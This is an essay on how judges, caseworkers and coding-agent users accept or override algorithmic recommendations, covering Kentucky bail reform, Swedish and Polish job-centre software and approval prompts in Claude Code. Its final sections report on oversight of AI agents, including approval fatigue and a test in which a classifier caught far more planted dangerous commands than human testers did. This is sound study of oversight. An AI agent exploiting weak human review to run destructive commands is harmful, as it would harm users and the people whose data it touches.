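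Kentucky has a single pretrial services agency for all of its 120 counties. From March 2011 to June 2013, its officers used one fixed version of a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. The agency built it from the state's own court records, using a regression to estimate how strongly each fact about a defendant predicted a missed court date or a new arrest. It then turned the results into points for twelve yes-or-no questions, which Albright lists:

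| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Another case already pending | 7 |
| Warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Earlier missed date for a criminal traffic offence | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
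| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

The total runs from 0 to 24. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

Suppose police arrest a man who has another case pending (7 points), once missed a court date for a misdemeanour (2), has a misdemeanour conviction (2) and has no settled local address (2). He scores 13, which is moderate risk. A man with the same 13 points who also has no job and nobody to support him scores 14, which is high risk. The officer told the judge only the risk level, so the judge would see different levels for these two men, who are one point apart, but the same level for men with 6 and 13 points.

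The bands rank defendants without giving a probability. A judge who heard "moderate" knew the defendant was riskier than someone in the low band, but not whether the chance of trouble was 10% or 40%.

The Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky adopted in July 2013 and Dane County used in its trial, adds up points for nine factors. Its designers derived the weights from 750,000 cases. COMPAS, the tool at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, uses far more inputs, and its workings are not public.

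### The reform of 2011

Before June 2011, a pretrial officer interviewed each defendant after booking, worked out the score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The officer described the defendant and the alleged incident and could mention the risk band. The judge then decided in a few minutes. Judges required no money for release in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases.

Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown considerably over the previous decade, and the legislature wanted to reduce it. House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended release without money bail for every defendant in the low or moderate risk band. It made no recommendation for the high band and left the calculation of risk unchanged. The bill also required officers to tell judges the risk band, which had been optional. A judge could still set money bail for any defendant by giving a reason, and a couple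 of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The recommendation covered about 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A cut-off that matched the judges' existing practice would have recommended release for scores below 4 rather than below 14. The legislature therefore asked for a much more lenient policy than judges had been following, without changing the prediction.

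Stevenson (2018) evaluated the reform as a whole in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. In the months after it took effect, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those in the low and moderate bands. The share who got out of jail before trial rose much less, because many defendants had managed to pay bail before the reform. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also increased.

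More than half of the initial rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. Kentucky had changed its scoring tool in the meantime, so the fall may not be due to the judges' habits alone. But it conflicts with the assumption in Wang and Baiocchi's simplified model that exposure to a tool raises agreement with it, since the judges' agreement fell over several years of exposure.

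### Separating the recommendation from the score

The reform ran to about 150 pages and changed several things at once. Under one provision, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed the mix of people who came before judges. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright excluded offences that no longer led to arrest. This left about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, a period in which the scoring did not change.

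Albright's first design compares low- and moderate-risk cases, which received a recommendation after the reform, with high-risk cases, which did not. Anything else that made Kentucky judges more lenient in June 2011 should also have affected the high-risk cases. The rate of release without money bail rose about 15 percentage points more in the low and moderate bands than in the high band, an increase of about 50% from a starting point of 31%.

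The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Before the reform, judges released 60% of defendants with a score of 0 without money bail, and the reform raised that rate by 14.8 percentage points. For defendants with a score of 13, the rate was 18% and rose by 10.1 percentage points.

If the share of defendants released without money bail, among those for whom the law recommended it, rose from 31% to roughly 46%, Kentucky's judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of these cases. Before the reform, they had set money bail in 69 of every 100 such cases, and afterwards they switched to the recommended decision in about 15 of those 69.

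The second design compares only defendants near the cut-off. People who score 13 and 14 are very similar, but after the reform only those who scored 13 had a recommendation for release. Judges released the 13s without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often than the 14s. However, the groups also differed in other ways. The 13s were labelled "moderate" and the 14s "high", and the 14s were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction.

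Both of those differences existed before the reform, when there was no recommendation and the gap between defendants scoring 13 and 14 was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting 6.5 from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail, that is an increase of about 40%.

One problem remains. Officers didn't have to mention the risk band before the reform, so some judges may have decided without it. In that case, the 6.5-point gap understates the effect of the label, and some of the 6.2 points come from judges hearing the label for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had used the bands by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't:

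- Before the reform, the gap in lenient decisions at this boundary was 7.9 points, and afterwards it was 9.9 points.
- If judges responded to the label in the same way whenever they heard it, they had heard it in about 7.9 / 9.9 = 80% of cases before the reform.
- The full effect of the label at the moderate-high boundary can then be at most 6.5 / 0.80 = 8.1 points.
- The 20% of cases in which the label was new account for at most 0.20 × 8.1 = 1.6 of the 6.2 points.

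The recommendation accounts for the remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off.

The range is less certain than it looks because it treats the estimated gaps as exact, and the gaps from before the reform rest on less than 12 weeks of data. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could also be due to chance. A separate check supports the conclusion, however. Albright looked at people with a score of 0 whom police had arrested for a misdemeanour. A judge could tell at once that they were low risk, so hearing the label would have added almost nothing. Before the reform, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and the reform still raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

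Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't show how much of the recommendation's effect remained after the later decline that Stevenson found.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains people for immigration violations, made a similar change in the opposite direction. Hausman (2024), whose study Albright describes, found that release rates fell by 50% after the agency's algorithm stopped recommending release. The agency changed the predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall.

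### Blame as an explanation

The Kentucky reform gave most judges little new information, because they already knew the risk band and the recommendation followed automatically from it. Albright argues that the reform still affected their decisions because a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a bad outcome away from the judge.

In Albright's model, a judge worries about two costs. Releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime is a visible mistake, which damages the judge's reputation. Detaining someone also has a cost for the judge, but nobody can show that the detention was a mistake. The judge therefore releases without money bail if:

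risk of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake < chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detention

Suppose that money bail always leads to detention, and that the judge's penalty is 40 for a visible mistake and 10 for detaining someone. The judge releases a defendant when the risk is below 10 / 40, or 25%. Releasing a defendant with a risk of 28% has an expected penalty of 0.28 × 40 = 11.2, which is more than 10, so the judge sets money bail.

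Now the legislature recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to that recommendation, so the mistake costs the judge only 30. The expected cost of release falls to 0.28 × 30 = 8.4, and the judge releases him. The threshold for detention has risen to 10 / 30, or 33%, although the predicted risk is still 28%.

Some defendants pay and go home. If only half of those with money bail stay in jail, both thresholds halve, to 12.5% and 16.7%, so the recommendation still raises the threshold by a third. Kentucky bans commercial bail bondsmen, who in most states put up the money for a fee, so a defendant there who can't raise the cash is more likely to remain in jail.

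The model predicts more lenient decisions where the law recommends release and no change where it recommends nothing, and Kentucky's figures show both. But judges might have reacted the same way for other reasons. Setting money bail now required a stated reason, which took slightly more effort, though giving a two-word reason over the phone is unlikely to explain a 50% rise. Judges may also have seen the law as an instruction from the legislature to jail fewer people and followed it out of duty. Albright's comparisons can't distinguish this motive from a wish to avoid blame.

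The direct evidence for blame is anecdotal. After New York restricted money bail, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A recommendation can also make it riskier to be lenient. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed people, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist described the same worry about a system that flags patients as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

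In McLaughlin and Spiess's broader model, a recommendation changes what the decision-maker prefers as well as what she believes. The reason can be institutional, such as a wish to avoid an audit, which is close to Albright's account. It can also be psychological, since people may treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel a departure that goes wrong as a loss.

The earlier example used costs of 40 and 10. If any departure from the recommendation adds a cost of 3, a judge advised to release does so when the risk is below (10 + 3) / 40, or 32.5%. A judge advised to detain releases only when the risk is below (10 − 3) / 40, or 17.5%. Defendants whose risk is between 17.5% and 32.5% therefore get whatever the software recommends. Moving the software's cut-off within that range would change outcomes in this group, even if every judge and every prediction stayed the same.

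The two explanations lead to different remedies. If judges follow recommendations because they fear blame, a court could reduce the recommendations' influence by protecting judges who depart from them for good reasons. If departing feels like a loss even when nobody is watching, that protection would not help much. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation in some cases, so that the judge has nothing to depart from. Nobody has tested these remedies against each other in a court. Albright has described the effect both ways, as reduced liability in the paper and as effects on "preferences" in a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

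### How often judges overrule the algorithm

The best evidence on how judges use their discretion comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 37,855 bail decisions that 62 judges made in an unnamed large city on the US east coast between October 2016 and March 2020.

The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It then recommends either detention or release, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person. A score of 6 for a new arrest always produces a recommendation to detain, which applied to about 16% of cases.

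Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. But the tool recommended release so much more often that the two kinds of override were about equally common, at roughly 9% and 10% of all cases. Defendants released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or get arrested than those released on the tool's advice. This doesn't prove that the releases were mistakes, because judges may have thought the extra risk was worth taking.

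The recommendation still influenced judges. When the risk score rose from 5 to 6 and the recommendation changed from release to detain, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points. Part of this drop may be a reaction to the higher score itself. Albright dealt with this problem in Kentucky by using data from before the reform.

The judges generally made their decision before the hearing, based largely on a report that contained the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's record. The report also included details that the algorithm ignored, such as the description of the charges and where the defendant lived. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, the defendant appeared by video, and the prosecutor was almost never there.

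One of these reports concerned a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The tool scored the risk of a new arrest at 4 and the risk of missing court at 5, and it recommended release with in-person check-ins. A pretrial officer recommended overriding this, citing a threat to others, evidence of mental illness and an earlier release for similar charges. Officers recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always for a harsher decision. A judge who follows such a recommendation counts as overriding the algorithm, so the override rate overstates how often judges reached a different view on their own.

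*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that judges' use of a risk assessment in Virginia's sentencing was "highly variable", even though others had praised it as a national model. Judges surveyed for the paper were also divided over whether such tools belonged in sentencing at all. Angelova and colleagues cite other descriptive studies in which judges frequently overrode recommendations, including one by Anwar, Bushway and Engberg of the RAND Corporation.

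### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

A judge who overrides the algorithm might be using information it lacks, or might be replacing a good prediction with a worse one. To tell which, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 16 such failures, the judge's choices were less accurate than the algorithm's. Using the same release rate keeps judges from looking worse just because they are more lenient than the algorithm.

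The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what those people would have done. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, depending on who was on shift. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others. Suppose that, among people with low scores, judges who released 80% had a misconduct rate of 14%, those who released 90% had a rate of 17%, and those who released 95% had a rate of 18.5%. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives 20%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone in the group.

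At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than if the algorithm had picked whom to release. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Both groups overrode it at similar rates, for people with similar scores and records, so an office that monitored only override rates could not tell the two groups apart.

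The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting money bail, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also reacted more strongly to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they were much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, and their decisions became no more accurate. This resembles Albright's blame model, since a recent scandal makes a visible mistake more damaging, but it could also be a simple error of judgment.

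The more accurate judges had about as many years of experience as the less accurate ones, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This is a correlation among only 62 judges.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released are reliable. Without those estimates, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The researchers got similar results when they made the estimates in different ways. The second assumption is that judges are trying only to prevent missed court dates and new crimes. The law in this city limits judges to that aim, and the results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests taken separately. But a judge who privately cares about keeping parents with their children would look less accurate on this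 measure while doing what she intended.

In the Dane County trial, seeing the algorithm's recommendation moved the judge slightly towards it, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, Imai and colleagues found that showing the recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

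The two studies may conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm choose which defendants to release but kept the judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the algorithm's recommendations as given, including the cut-offs its designers had chosen. An algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend cash bail too often. The studies also covered different places and tools, so neither shows whether judges in general are better or worse than algorithms.

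Studies of other professions also give mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who more often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse staff. They also cite research in which many physicians' departures from guidelines on a heart condition were no better than random. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know when a guideline doesn't apply.

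### Miscalculated guidelines and lenient treatment of the young

Sentencing offers a test of how judges respond to a wrong recommendation. Many American states have advisory guidelines, under which court staff calculate a recommended sentence from a worksheet about the offence and the offender's record. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that about 10% of worksheets in Maryland contained calculation errors, so judges received recommendations for some defendants that were too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the case. This resembles the experiments with loaded dice, except that the sentences were real and the judges had reason to believe the numbers.

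The errors affected sentences. For drug offences, the guidelines themselves accounted for about half of the overall association between recommended and actual sentences. If, for example, sentences were eight months longer when the recommendation was ten months longer, about four of those eight months would be due to the recommendation. The rest would arise because serious offences get longer recommendations and judges would punish them more heavily anyway.

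The pattern was similar for violent offences when the mistaken recommendation was too high, but judges responded more strongly when it was too low. The researchers found no effect for property offences. They suggest that judges see so many property cases that they don't need the worksheet. Familiarity with the task may protect against a wrong recommendation, as it partly did for the experienced radiologists.

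A judge who passes a longer sentence because of an arithmetic error in a recommendation has made a worse decision by following it, despite having the final say. Checking the sum would often have caught the mistake.

Virginia added risk scores to sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use Virginia and Kentucky as case studies to argue that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they found that Virginia judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

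Age was a large part of the reason. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high risk scores, but judges systematically treated them leniently. Courts have long regarded young offenders as less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may agree with the prediction but think it should count for less.

Overrides are harder to assess in sentencing than in bail. Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied had one lawful aim, so a higher misconduct rate at the same release rate is evidence of worse decisions. A sentencing judge may weigh punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation and the defendant's blameworthiness, but the score covers only the risk of reoffending. An override could therefore make the prediction less accurate while serving one of the court's other aims.

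### Control over a decision and the quality of the decision

Judges who often overrule an algorithm are not just approving its recommendations, but their decisions may still be bad. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges made more mistakes by using their discretion than they would have by following the algorithm, though following it would have given them less control over who went to jail. The more accurate 10% used their discretion well. In Maryland, judges who followed a miscalculated recommendation gave up some control and made worse decisions.

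People who think judges should have the final say can accept that most judges predict less accurately than an algorithm. The right to decide may still be valuable because an elected or appointed judge can answer for the decision, or because the defendant is entitled to a hearing before a person. But anyone who defends this right because judges catch the algorithm's mistakes needs evidence that judges correct more mistakes than they introduce.

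Judges making bail decisions also control both how many people to jail and which ones. An algorithm that ranks defendants by risk can help them choose which ones, but as Albright points out, the ranking doesn't determine what share of defendants should go free. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that using an algorithm to choose whom to detain could reduce the number of people in jail by 42% without increasing crime, or reduce crime while keeping the jail population constant. Choosing between these is a policy decision that data about individual defendants can't settle.

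Kentucky's reform mainly affected how many people judges released. The risk scores stayed the same, but the legislature set a cut-off of 14, under which judges were expected to require money bail from far fewer defendants. Judges kept their formal authority in every case, but in practice the legislature gained some control over the release rate. Judges regained much of that control over the next few years.

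A court could instead let judges choose the release rate and let the algorithm choose whom to release at that rate. Estimates by Angelova and colleagues suggest that this would make about nine in ten of the judges they studied more accurate and the rest less accurate. The researchers say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones, even with more than three years of data. This makes it hard to improve the results further by letting only those judges override the algorithm.

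## Caseworkers and users of AI agents: when rejecting takes more effort than accepting

A Kentucky judge who set money bail against the recommendation had to give a reason, but two words over the phone were enough. Many caseworkers have to do more to reject a recommendation. They may need to write a justification, get a committee's approval or leave a record that a supervisor can check, while accepting takes one click. Rejecting also takes more effort for people who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer step by step. They can approve a step without understanding it, but must understand it to find a reason to refuse.

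Each rejection takes only a little effort, but the reviewer has to make that effort again in every case. A caseworker has to write the same kind of explanation each time she rejects a recommendation, and the benefit goes to the applicants rather than to her. By contrast, an employee who leaves a pension plan fills in one form and lives with the result for years.

### How accepting unread becomes the cheaper habit

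Suppose the caseworker's office starts asking for a written explanation whenever she rejects a recommendation. Reading a file properly takes her 4 minutes, and explaining a rejection takes another 10. Accepting takes one click, whether or not she has read the file. She cares about getting cases right and would gladly spend an hour to prevent one wrong decision. If reading a file always reveals a mistake, it is worth her time when:

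p × (b − k) > r

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, b is the 60 minutes she would give to prevent a wrong decision, k is the 10 minutes of explaining and r is the 4 minutes of reading.

| Share of recommendations she expects to be wrong | Value of reading a file if rejecting takes one click | Value of reading a file if rejecting needs an explanation | Does she read, at 4 minutes a file? |
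|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes | Yes, in both cases |
| 7% | 4.2 minutes | 3.5 minutes | Only if rejecting takes one click |
| 5% | 3.0 minutes | 2.5 minutes | No, in neither case |

At 7%, she would have to write an explanation for only about one file in fourteen, but the requirement is enough to stop her from reading all of them.

Most of the time goes to reading, however. At a 5% error rate, she has to read 20 files on average to find one mistake, which takes 80 minutes, and the explanation adds only 10. If the office put the key evidence on the screen and halved her reading time, checking the files would be worthwhile at any error rate above 4%, even with the explanation.

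Having to explain a rejection also affects her decision when she has read a file and is unsure. If she considers wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting equally bad, she should reject whenever she thinks the recommendation is more than 50% likely to be wrong. The 10 minutes of writing raise that threshold to about 58%, so she accepts some recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong.

A caseworker's estimate of the software's error rate may never improve. If she accepts its recommendations without reading the files, she doesn't see the mistakes, and the software looks reliable to her. A successful appeal would correct that impression only if somebody told her about it.

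The value of 60 minutes is the official's own. A wrong refusal could leave an applicant without a home, so accepting a recommendation unread can be terrible for the applicant even when it makes sense for a busy official. The calculation also leaves out the risk that an official who wrongly rejects a recommendation may take the blame alone, much like the judges in Albright's model.

### The Home Office's tool for immigration cases

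The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies a set of rules to immigration records, recommends what officials should consider doing next, and ranks the results by priority. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained some of the tool's documentation after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. The group argues that heavy workloads and backlogs make it tempting to approve recommendations without looking critically at them.

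The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, includes the Home Office's reply. The Home Office told the ICO that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system.

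Both accounts of the design can be true, because an office without acceptance targets can still make rejecting harder than accepting. But the extra step in the casework system weakens Privacy International's argument a little. If an official who accepts a recommendation must then do more work to carry it out, accepting takes more effort than the single click suggests. The extra step also gives the official another chance to notice a mistake, although someone who has already accepted may treat it as a formality.

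Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC is for. Privacy International says that the training material mentions recommendations about immigration bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens apply to stay in the UK. The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which cases to prioritise, and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail, or what bail conditions to set. The regulator reviewed the unpublished material and accepted the Home Office's description.

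That ruling, from November 2024, allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of the documents. It did not decide whether the human review was good enough. Privacy International raised that question in a separate complaint to the same regulator on 18 August 2025. The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that in some cases the human review may be too limited to count in law. The group's page on the complaint reports no outcome.

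Even a ruling on the design would not establish how officials behave. To show that, the Home Office would have to publish how many recommendations officials reject and how many wrong ones they accept. Its stated quality check is an annual review of a random sample of data from the tool's features and rules. This review could find faulty rules, but it would not show whether officials notice them.

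### Polish job centres and the 0.58%

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were put in the third profile, which gave them access to almost none of the regular programmes. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software calculated a profile, and the counsellor then accepted or changed it.

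Counsellors had to write a justification to change a profile but not to accept it, and the software reminded them that it recorded every change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry statistics showing that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. Nearly half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it but rarely did. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports a somewhat higher figure from later research, still below 4%.

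Counsellors had little time to form a view of their own. In 2014, there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low rate of changes mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

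They don't seem to have accepted the recommendations out of confidence in the software. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. So the 0.58% was not a sign of satisfied staff.

Yet the figure also understates how much counsellors influenced the results, because they chose how to enter the answers. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor told the researchers that she selected "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address. If the problem was hygiene, she selected a lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever score the software produced.

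Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers. If someone would accept a long commute only for good pay, the counsellor had to record them as either willing or unwilling. This choice could change the profile, but a log of accepted and changed profiles would not record it as an override. It was also harder to challenge, because the unemployed person could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal.

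Making recommendations harder to reject may therefore have led staff to use some of their discretion in ways nobody could check. The evidence comes from interviews in a limited number of offices, so it can't show how often this happened.

The ministry influenced the profiles much more than the counsellors did. It set the formula so that about 20% of people would fall into the first profile, 60% into the second and 20% into the third. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that officials expected this adjustment to change the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people, while counsellors' corrections affected 0.58% of cases.

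Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had specified the personal data the system used in a regulation instead of a law passed by parliament. The government then abolished the system. According to *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, the ability of staff in such offices to supervise an algorithm depends on policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself, as well as on each person's attention.

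### More departures in Sweden, and worse targeting

Sweden's employment service uses software that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends either searching alone or joining a support programme. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. On average, caseworkers departed from the recommendation in about 13.5% of cases, more than 20 times the official Polish rate.

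The effort of rejecting a recommendation depended on what the caseworker wanted to do instead. The main programme, Job Search Assistance, consists of coaching and job referrals from private companies. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give it to someone the software had not recommended for it, and had to record a reason to withhold it from someone the software had recommended for it. Most other departures from the recommendation required neither. Caseworkers recorded 3,161 reasons and wrote 86% of them in their own words, although the form offered eight ready-made categories. Those who had decided to reject a recommendation were evidently willing to write a line about it, but the records don't show how many others accepted a recommendation to avoid having to write a reason.

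Caseworkers' departures from the software's recommendations did not help jobseekers on average. The booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so Rambjer could use the method that Angelova and colleagues had developed for bail decisions. Among jobseekers whom caseworkers left to search alone, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the software had chosen the same number of people. About 20% of caseworkers did better than the software. Caseworkers who departed from its recommendations more often had lower employment among all their jobseekers.

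Some of this may reflect different aims rather than poor judgment. Caseworkers also had to consider who would benefit most from a programme, which the software did not predict. When they let someone search alone and recorded good job prospects as the reason, they identified people with good prospects better than random selection would have. They also gave more places to people born in Sweden, whom the software had recommended for programmes less often than their job prospects warranted. But employment among people born in Sweden fell as a result, and employment among immigrants did not change.

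These results complicate the case against making rejection harder than acceptance. If most departures from the recommendation make decisions worse, a rule that discourages them improves the average decision while reducing the caseworker's control. The Swedish software was not very accurate, though. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and the service replaced it with a new version in April 2023.

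### Which of these figures show influence

Staff also reportedly accept most ratings from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, harm themselves or break the terms of temporary leave. Prison professionals interview each inmate every six months and enter their findings, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 staff, known as validators, then confirm or change the rating. A senior official in the Catalan justice department said that the validators' ratings match the software's "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

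An official gave this estimate in an interview, and it measures only how often validators agree with the software. The software calculates its rating from findings entered by psychologists, social workers and other professionals, and validators look at the same findings. Validators could therefore agree with the software this often whether they worked out the rating themselves or simply confirmed the one they saw.

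Validators also get little feedback that would make them doubt a rating. In a 2014 evaluation, about 82% of the inmates the software rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. Those ratings weren't necessarily mistakes, because an inmate can be riskier than average and still not reoffend.

The figures from public offices measure different things:

| Setting | Reported figure | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
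| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Validators' rating matches the software's in at least 95% of cases | Agreement only |
| Job centres, Poland | Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles | Agreement only, and counsellors had shaped some of the results themselves |
| Employment service, Sweden | Caseworkers departed from 13.5% of recommendations | How often they departed and with what results, but not how far the software influenced the rest |
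| Immigration detention, US | Release rates halved after the software stopped recommending release | Influence, mixed with the effect of a change in the predictions |

Hausman's study of US immigration detention is the only one of the four that compares decisions made under different recommendations, so it can provide evidence that recommendations influence decisions, which a match rate can't. But the predictions changed too, so officers may have detained more people because they saw higher risk levels, because they no longer had a recommendation to cite, or both.

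Rambjer cites a cleaner test, a trial by Behncke and colleagues (2006) in which a random group of caseworkers in an employment service received a tool that recommended programmes. They followed its recommendations so rarely that the trial found no significant difference in jobseekers' employment. Caseworkers in employment offices have therefore ranged from largely ignoring such software to changing almost none of its results, so high acceptance is unlikely to be a general habit of officials.

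### Approval prompts in a coding agent

Users of AI agents make the same kind of decision much more often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked the user for permission before most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave the figure as 97%.

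Both figures measure agreement. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret because the tasks, the users and the model may all have changed in between.

Refusing a command takes about as little effort as approving it, so nearly all the effort goes into understanding it. Suppose that takes 20 seconds and one command in 2,000 would do serious damage. The user would spend about 11 hours reading to catch one dangerous command. If she would lose only a day's work to the damage, reading every command isn't worth it to her. It may still be worth it to her employer or its customers, because an agent can publish a company's confidential code or delete other people's data.

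Many users had already arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others allowed general-purpose programming tools, which has practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. The approval rate excludes actions that ran without a prompt, so it is a poor measure of how much users supervised the agent overall.

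### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether users would notice a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

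Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier in its "auto mode", a separate AI model that checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's figures for the disagreements make it possible to work out the whole comparison:

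| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Adding a human reviewer to an automated check helps most if the person catches what the software misses, which these testers rarely did.

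Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the commands' timing was randomized. If testers who approved everything quickly also got through more prompts, some of the decline would reflect which testers got that far rather than fatigue.

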